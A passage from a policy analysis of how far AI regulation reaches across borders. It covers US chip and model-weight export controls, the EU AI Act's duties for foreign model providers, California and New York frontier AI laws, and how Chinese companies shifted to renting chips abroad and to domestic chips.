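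Opponents of the rule can cite the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that the House would not have voted to give BIS this power if BIS already had it. Supporters of the rule can reply that Congress often passes laws to clarify or broaden an existing power, and that the bill would cover rentals that the rule does not. Either way, a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

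The rule also contains claims about data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access in the past. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If BIS treated some of those arrangements as violations, operators could face penalties for a service that BIS's own published opinions had led them to think was legal.

The rule would be difficult to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally requires agencies to consult the public before issuing rules and allows courts to overturn arbitrary decisions. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether or had violated the Constitution.

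The rule also has an odd origin. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce technical provisions that others drafted, though outside drafting does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it.

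### Reactions, and the limits of American leverage

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". AIAIAI.FYI reported on December 5 that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or canceled since the rule. This figure is not an estimate of the industry's losses, because it includes deals that may go ahead once an operator has a license.

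In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls, because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure could be violating Chinese law. A multinational company that obeys one government may therefore face penalties from the other.

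The Huawei warning also shows that BIS can claim authority over a chip without controlling it. BIS can argue that the foreign direct product rule covers an Ascend chip made with American tools in a Chinese factory, but it cannot cut off the supply of chips that a Chinese company makes and sells in China, where Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia.

A data center in Malaysia would be in between. If it bought only Huawei chips, the threat to withhold Nvidia's would not matter. The United States could still put the operator on the Entity List or restrict its access to other American goods, and many companies would be reluctant to risk that. An operator with few American suppliers or customers would have less to lose.

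American rules can still restrict the chips TSMC makes for other designers, because TSMC depends on American tools. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered through another Chinese chip designer. BIS then required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to get around the shortage of advanced manufacturing in China.

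American leverage over foreign clouds will last as long as operators prefer chips that depend on American technology and cannot easily get others. Most operators are in that position now. But every license BIS refuses gives Chinese customers another reason to use Huawei's chips, and Chinese factories another reason to replace the American tools that bring their products under the foreign direct product rule.

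## How far do rules on developers and models reach abroad?

American chip rules can still apply when a chip moves from Taiwan to Malaysia, because a chip is in only one place at a time. A model can serve customers in a hundred countries from a single data center, so rules on developers and model API providers usually depend on where the company is established or where it sells its product.

A country where a developer is established can inspect its offices, question its staff and order it to stop work, even on a model that nobody outside the company has used. A country also has power over developers based elsewhere that sell their products there, but only while they want access to its market. The European Union has to rely mostly on this second kind of power. Of the 12 developers that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 as having trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, only Mistral AI was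 European.

### Whom does the EU AI Act bind?

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The provider is usually the developer. Supplying a model for free also counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

The Act can also cover AI systems, its term for products built on models, even when only their outputs reach Europe, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. For example, a New York recruitment firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a client in Paris could have duties under the Act.

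Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. These duties apply to training that may have taken place outside Europe, in Texas for example, before any European used the model.

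A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the regulator's requests. It must end the arrangement if it believes the provider is breaking its obligations. This gives the regulator a contact in the EU, but fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so having a representative does not guarantee payment.

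### What can the AI Office do?

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

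It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover is above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion, while one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Refusing to provide information or access can itself lead to a fine.

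The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. It also gained wider authority over products in 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office alone supervises AI systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. A company like OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one regulator for its chatbot, instead of one in each member state.

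That change came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus also postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain harmful AI practices |
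| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers, and disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, and machine-readable marking by older systems |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |
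| December 2, 2027 | Main rules on high-risk systems (postponed) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules on high-risk systems built into regulated products (postponed) |

The extra time for older models covers most of the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, at least those on sale in Europe. Many of them will probably have few users left by August 2027.

### An American seller and a Chinese download

Suppose a Texas company with no European office has an annual turnover of €2 billion, of which €100 million comes from European customers who use its new model through an API. It has placed the model on the EU market, so it must appoint a representative and comply with the Act. If it refuses to give the AI Office its test results, the maximum fine is €60 million, which is more than half its annual European sales. The company therefore has a strong reason to cooperate if it wants to stay in Europe.

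If the AI Office asked a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could close its European accounts and continue serving everyone else. European rules can still change what customers elsewhere receive, because a developer that improves its safety testing for Europe may find it cheaper to use the same process everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The effect is likely to be stronger for training, which a developer does once for all its customers, than for settings it can change by country.

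If a Chinese company publishes model weights that Europeans can download, it is placing the model on the EU market under the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. If the license is free and open and the required information is public, the company needs neither a representative nor most of the technical documentation, but it still has to provide the copyright policy and the training summary. These exemptions don't apply if the model poses a systemic risk. That could well be the case for Z.AI, since Epoch AI listed two of its models above the compute threshold.

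The law therefore binds the Chinese company about as strictly as the Texan one, but the AI Office has much less leverage over it. The company may earn nothing in Europe, so it has little to lose from being shut out of the European market.

European companies that use the weights don't necessarily take over the missing duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. Most companies that fine-tune the model would stay far below it. They would be responsible for their own products, but the AI Office couldn't easily enforce the rules against anyone responsible for the model itself.

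### Leaving Europe out

A provider can avoid a rule that applies only to products sold in a jurisdiction by not selling there. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Its main complaint was about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, rather than the AI Act.

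The license for Llama 3.2, released that September, carried this out by withholding rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. It made an exception for end users of products that contained the models, so a French customer could use a product that an American company had built on them, even though a French startup could not build its own.

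Withholding a model can also shift legal duties to European companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. This discourages businesses from using a withheld model, but makes those that do responsible for training they did not carry out and may be unable to document.

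### California and New York

California has an unusually strong position because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including revenue from affiliates.

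These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, because a rule based only on sales could miss those risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

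New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws can reach developers from outside the state. SB 53 defines a developer by what it has trained, without mentioning where it is based. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so the law applies to a California company with New York customers. A developer could argue that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale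 of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

That decision helps states most when a developer sells to their residents. A foreign developer with a large enough model might meet SB 53's definition, but a court would probably lack authority over it if it had no customers, staff or other connection to California.

The thresholds exclude most AI companies, and the duties are fairly light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Developers therefore have less reason to fight these laws in court or avoid customers in those states.

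### Could Congress override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing so anyway. By then, Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Congress is the more serious threat to these laws.

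In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could cover all three states' laws on frontier developers. In July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft and would set national rules for advanced AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

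In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Until Congress passes such a bill, developers have to follow the state laws.

A federal law would give developers one set of duties and could use powers that states lack, such as export controls and sanctions against foreign companies. But if Congress overrode the state laws without adding equivalent duties, California would lose its right to information about how companies based there use models internally.

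### Controlling the export of weights

The United States has also tried to regulate models as it regulates chips, by controlling the export of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that a single leak could be permanent because anyone who obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere.

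The rule treated possible recipients very differently:

| Recipient of the weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies, storing them outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | No individual license if the data center met security standards |
| A company headquartered elsewhere | License required, and normally refused |
| The general public, by open publication | No license required |

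A developer might therefore have needed permission to give its weights to one Brazilian company but could have published them worldwide without it. BIS defended the exemption for open weights by arguing that they helped small businesses and safety researchers, and that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

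Open models also affected which closed models needed a license. A closed model was exempt if its training used less compute than it would take to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported without a license. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was available to download. Companies could also fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights closed without a license, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

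The control also applied to some weights that foreigners had trained abroad. The rule, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended the foreign direct product rule to weights by treating a data center like a factory. If the data center's major equipment included controlled chips, the weights it produced could fall under American law. An Emirati company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed American permission to send its own weights to Egypt.

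*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. The threshold was also about twice the training compute of the most advanced models at the time. This is a good criticism of how little the rule would have stopped in early 2025, but BIS had designed it for the next generation of closed models.

American developers would probably have noticed the security requirements more than the license refusals, because they rarely want to give their best weights to anyone else. Under one requirement, any connection fast enough to leak all the weights within six months had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a two-terabyte file of weights, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second, which a popular service would easily exceed just by answering its users.

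The control on model weights, 4E091, was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced its plan to drop the rule two days before companies had to start complying, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The November 2026 chip rule removed 4E091 without replacing it, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Foreign access to hosted models

The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model through an app or API. BIS wanted the rest of the world to benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure data centers.

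An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act of 2024, could have gone further by letting the government require licenses to export certain AI systems, including those with safeguards meant to prevent dangerous use. It passed a House committee by 43 votes to 3 but never became law. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) warned that the bill's definition could arguably cover most advanced AI.

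Brookings was particularly worried about universities, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Foreign nationals made up 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences, according to a 2021 report it cites. A broad license requirement could therefore have stopped a university from giving most of its AI researchers the tools they needed.

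Among pending bills, the Remote Access Security Act comes closest to covering hosted models, but its supporters have focused mainly on rented chips. The act would probably be hard to apply to a chatbot now that BIS has removed weights from its control list. The Senate's September draft could affect foreign users more directly, since blocking a model's release would keep it from customers everywhere. The government has already restricted foreign access to a hosted model once, with its disputed order on Claude Fable.

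### Private borders

Providers often restrict foreign customers without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and neither includes China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies controlled from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country. A Singapore startup 60% owned by a Shenzhen company cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

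Anthropic's rule resembles the ownership test in the November 2026 chip rule but has no minimum amount of computing. It also applies worldwide without raising questions of jurisdiction, since Anthropic can refuse to serve a customer. A government would need an inspector, a court or another country's help to achieve the same result.

However, a contract covers only the companies that sign it. When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said its own service offering OpenAI's models in China had not changed. Even when every authorized seller applies the same policy, customers can lie about who owns them or go through a reseller, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed. A provider can also relax its policy at any time, so a government that relies on private restrictions has no guarantee they will last.

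### Fining a company that isn't there

European regulators have found it hard to punish a company with no local presence. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and it warned Dutch organizations that using the service was illegal.

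The same problem would arise with a fine under the AI Act if the provider had no European assets. The AI Office could still pressure the provider's European customers or the companies that distribute its product. This could be very effective against a provider that sells through Amazon or Microsoft, because both have large European businesses to protect.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what it did with users' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then, the DeepSeek app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Berlin's data protection commissioner later reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which required them to decide whether to remove it in Germany.

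Removing an app makes it harder for ordinary users to send their data to DeepSeek, but it doesn't remove the company's models from Europe. Italians could still download DeepSeek's published weights and run them on their own computers or rented chips without any contact with the company.

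## Where does AI activity move when one layer is regulated?

When a rule restricts an activity in one place and the activity continues somewhere else or in another form, the result is called displacement. It can take four forms:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplier | A customer suspended by one cloud operator signs up with another |
| Country | A developer moves a training run from China to Malaysia |
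| Layer | A company that cannot buy chips rents them, or pays to use a finished model |
| Technique | A developer distills or fine-tunes a model because it lacks the chips to train one from scratch |

Activity can shift to another layer and another country in one move, as when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Indonesia because it cannot buy them.

### Measuring displacement

A rule's net effect is the activity it blocks minus the activity that reappears elsewhere. Higher prices elsewhere reduce how much reappears. Suppose a buyer can afford 1,000 chip-years (the use of 1,000 chips for a year) from its usual supplier, and a rule stops that supplier from serving it. If other suppliers charge 50% more, the same money buys 1,000 ÷ 1.5 = 667 chip-years. The rule therefore cuts the buyer's use by 333 chip-years, or one-third, even though the buyer can still get as many chips as it can pay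 for.

The result changes if the buyer finds more money or if other suppliers run out of chips:

| What the buyer finds elsewhere | Chip-years obtained | Net cut |
|---|---|---|
| Same price, plenty of chips | 1,000 | None |
| Price 50% higher | 667 | 33% |
| Price 50% higher, but the buyer raises its budget by 20% | 800 | 20% |
| Price 50% higher, and only 400 chip-years available | 400 | 60% |

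In the last case the buyer spends only 60% of its budget, because there is nothing left to buy.

A government may also care about what it can see. If the buyer moves from an operator that verifies its customers to one that doesn't, the government loses information even if the buyer ends up with fewer chips.

### Renting chips abroad

The best-documented case of displacement followed the American export controls on AI chips. Until November 2026, those controls kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips but allowed them to rent the same chips in other countries.

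In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data center in Indonesia, where INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using them remotely. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker, which supplied 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Indosat bought the servers only after securing INF Tech as a customer, so demand for rented chips created a new supplier.

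The Financial Times reported a larger deal involving Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies. As quoted by Wccftech, the newspaper found that a single customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese company, for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter said the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Barron's also named Tencent. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

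ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the biggest plans of the three. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, on a cluster of about 36,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

All three arrangements would be far above the limit in the November 2026 rule, which is about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips for Chinese customers:

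| Customer | Operator | Location | Blackwell chips | Multiple of the 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Indonesia | About 2,300 | 7 |
| Tencent | Datasection | Japan and Australia | Up to 15,000 | Up to 45 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 (planned) | 109 |

The timing suggests that the export controls were a major reason Chinese companies rented these chips. TechSpot reported that, according to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance had steadily moved the training of their newest language models to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies might have rented some of the chips anyway, since ByteDance, for example, has users all over the world.

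*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports an argument that individual renters are too small to matter much. On this view, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model, but training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. That is right if the comparison is with OpenAI, which was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, while INF Tech had the equivalent of about 5,000. However, at 40% utilization, INF Tech's cluster could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about eight weeks.

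### How much computing power does China rent?

Nobody has a reliable count of how much US compute China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything available to rent after subtracting the chips that American frontier developers use. The lower figure is the sum of the deals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million.

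Together with earlier estimates by Epoch AI, these figures give a rough picture of where China's computing power comes from:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally | About 1 million |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 |
| Rented chips | 670,000 to 1 million |
| Total | 2.3 to 2.7 million |

The estimates cover slightly different dates, and the true amount of smuggling could be less than half or more than twice the figure from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). But the total is close to the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimated how much computing Chinese companies need instead of counting their chips. If the table is roughly right, China got more than half of its AI computing power by going around the chip controls.

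The controls' net effect depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, which is unknown, so these figures don't show that the controls failed by more than half. If the companies would have owned 5 million H100-equivalents, the controls blocked 4 million, and the companies recovered 1.3 to 1.7 million of those (33 to 42%) through smuggling and renting. If they would have owned only 3 million, the controls blocked 2 million and the companies recovered 67 to 83%. Both calculations understate displacement in one respect, because some of the legally owned chips are Huawei chips bought as substitutes for Nvidia's.

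Renting was also growing quickly. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that remote access would supply China with 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that this could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by then.

### Switching to Chinese chips

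The November 2026 rule restricted renting too, and with both buying and renting harder, Chinese companies began shifting spending to domestic chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report from December 2, found that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rentals to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them.

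The beneficiaries include Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's chip units. None of the three buyers had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule.

Spending may move more easily than computing power. Reuters' sources said Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. TSMC had also suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips because of the rule. In the short run, if Tencent replaces its Nvidia chips by buying more of a fixed supply of Huawei chips, some other Chinese company gets fewer, so China as a whole has not replaced the Nvidia chips.

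The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's output equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. The rental forecast was for growth of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Even if Huawei could match its 2026 output that year and supply all of it to customers who had lost access to rented chips, it would replace less than a quarter of that growth. Other Chinese chipmakers and new factories would raise the share.

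The Hudson Institute, which made the estimate, favors strict controls, but the Chinese companies' own plans also suggest a shortage. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for data center capacity. The situation resembles the last case in the table of chip-years, in which the buyer has money left over because it cannot find enough chips.

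The rule seems to have affected smaller developers sooner. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that losing access to overseas chips could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also expected delays and said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). These companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they hope the United States will grant licenses, but they also have a reason to understate it to reassure their investors.

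The United States caused only part of the shift to Chinese chips. Tan notes that the Chinese government had already required technology companies to use more of them. That requirement would probably have moved some spending to Huawei even if renting had stayed legal.

Foreign data centers could switch to Chinese chips too, since operators in countries such as Malaysia now face the cost of checking who their customers are. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) predicts that lenders will review loans to Asian data centers that have ByteDance or Tencent as customers. But Chinese suppliers have few chips to export for now, so an operator that gave up Nvidia's chips might wait a long time for replacements.

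### Renting in the United States or buying servers

The November 2026 rule apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. Chinese companies have used American data centers before. TweakTown's *Loophole* describes a report by The Information that ByteDance had rented Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

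If AI activity moves to American cloud providers, that could help the US government, which can legally use those providers to collect intelligence on foreigners. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent elsewhere. For the same reason, they may choose slower Chinese chips over faster American ones that the US government can monitor.

A law can also cover one type of cloud service and miss another. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act would cover customers who rent chips directly. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that these customers could instead train their models on a managed platform, where the operator sets up and runs the machines. IAPS wants the bill to cover both types of service.

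There is less evidence of a move from rented chips to self-owned servers. In August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips of their own, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so each delivery equaled roughly an eighth of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. The deliveries came after both governments had relaxed their restrictions and three months before the rule on renting, so the rule cannot have caused them. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

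Buying servers is more realistic for smaller jobs. Someone who wants to avoid a cloud operator's identity checks and needs only 32 chips to run a model could buy them secondhand. The seller might ask few questions, and no operator would have a record of how the buyer used the chips. A rule on cloud operators could therefore drive the customers it was meant to identify away from the cloud, although no one has measured how often this happens.

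### Using someone else's model

A company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model can copy one through distillation or fine-tune an open-weight model, both of which take less compute. With about 760 H100s, just under the limit in the November 2026 rule, a Chinese customer could perform 10^24 operations in about 39 days. That is usually more than enough to fine-tune a model trained with 10^26 operations.

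American agencies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models since late 2024, two years after the first controls on advanced AI chips. The chip shortage gave those companies a stronger reason to distill, but distillation saves money for any developer behind the frontier. So the dates alone cannot show how much of the distillation the controls caused.

Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips, because a developer still has to train its own model on the copied answers. Z.AI, which the agencies accused of distilling GPT-5.5, fell behind schedule when the United States restricted rented chips. In Z.AI's case, distillation seems to have reduced the need for chips without eliminating it.

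### The 2023 dispute over cloud limits

In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for advice on rented chips. Heim and Egan replied that a blanket ban on renting to China would reduce American companies' market share, encourage China to develop its own chips, send customers to countries with fewer rules, and deprive the United States of intelligence about Chinese AI. They added that if a rule applied only to American operators, those operators might transfer ownership of their overseas data centers to foreign companies.

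CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also advised against restricting American operators. It thought few Chinese companies were trying to rent controlled chips from them and that the problem was "likely minimal" as long as China's chips were not too far behind. It saw the biggest danger in Chinese cloud companies buying chips for their data centers abroad, which the department had just restricted.

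Supporters of cloud limits argue that it makes little sense to ban selling a chip to a customer who can still use it over the internet. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls.

CSET's estimate of the problem is badly out of date. It explicitly depended on a small gap between Chinese and foreign chips, but Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. The incentive to rent foreign chips grew with that gap. The restriction on Chinese-owned data centers abroad may also have pushed their owners toward renting.

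Heim and Egan correctly predicted which way customers would move, since Chinese companies shifted money to domestic chips after the November 2026 rule. But these companies had already been renting computing power in less regulated countries for years before the United States limited cloud access, so unrestricted access had not kept them in American data centers.

It didn't give the United States much information either. As far as King knows, cloud providers do not tell the government how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk argues that the government cannot know how China uses this computing without something like a know-your-customer scheme. Heim and Egan had recommended such a scheme, but the Commerce Department never finished the one it proposed in January 2024. For nearly three years, the United States therefore had neither the restriction nor the information that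 was supposed to make it unnecessary.

The chip controls had a large effect, even though renting weakened them considerably. IAPS calculates that, even by King's lower estimate, renting would increase China's access to advanced computing by about 60%. But all of China's computing power, including smuggled and rented chips, was probably less than twice what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

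Heim and Egan also argued that the United States could wait, because it could quickly cut off rented chips once the danger was clear. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that late restrictions can still work. However, Chinese companies keep the models they trained before the cutoff, and some have published the weights.

### Evidence from crime and climate policy

Researchers have measured displacement for much longer in other fields. Criminologists, for example, have tested whether better locks or street lighting only move crime elsewhere. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 tests for displacement. They found displacement in 26% of the tests and the opposite in 27%, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also fell in places or for offenses that the measure did not target. In the 13 studies that allowed them to compare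 the size of the effects, when crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the target area.

Climate policy has a similar problem, called carbon leakage. If a carbon price closes a steel mill in Germany and another country's mills make the steel instead, some of the emissions move abroad. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home. In a 2014 review of 25 economic modeling studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found rates of 5 to 25%, with an average of 14%. At the average rate, a cut of 100 tons at home would reduce global emissions by 86 tons. Later research on actual trade under the EU's carbon market found little evidence of leakage, perhaps because companies received many free permits.

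In both fields, displacement is usually incomplete, so showing that some activity moves is a poor argument against a rule. Researchers still need to measure the places that activity might move to, because counting only Nvidia's sales to China would have made the chip controls look much more successful than they were.

The numbers are unlikely to apply to AI. Many burglars act on an easy opportunity and give up when it disappears, while ByteDance can spend billions of dollars looking for another supplier. A steel mill takes years to build and steel is expensive to ship, whereas a developer can send its data to a foreign data center in days if the center has free chips. Displacement in AI is therefore likely to be higher than in either field when chips are plentiful and lower when they are scarce.

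The harm from activity that a rule fails to stop also differs across these cases. Preventing 74 burglaries out of 100 is a clear success, and each ton of carbon does about the same damage. But a rule meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model could fail even if it blocked 99 attempts out of 100.

Crime prevention measures can reduce crime beyond their targets, partly because offenders don't know exactly where a measure ends. This effect, called diffusion of benefits, seems to apply to AI regulation too, because companies can be just as uncertain about a new rule. Nvidia, for example, stopped shipping H200s to China although the US government had approved some sales. For the US government, this is a benefit beyond the rule itself, but companies lose revenue when the government's lack of clarity leads them to cancel harmless business.

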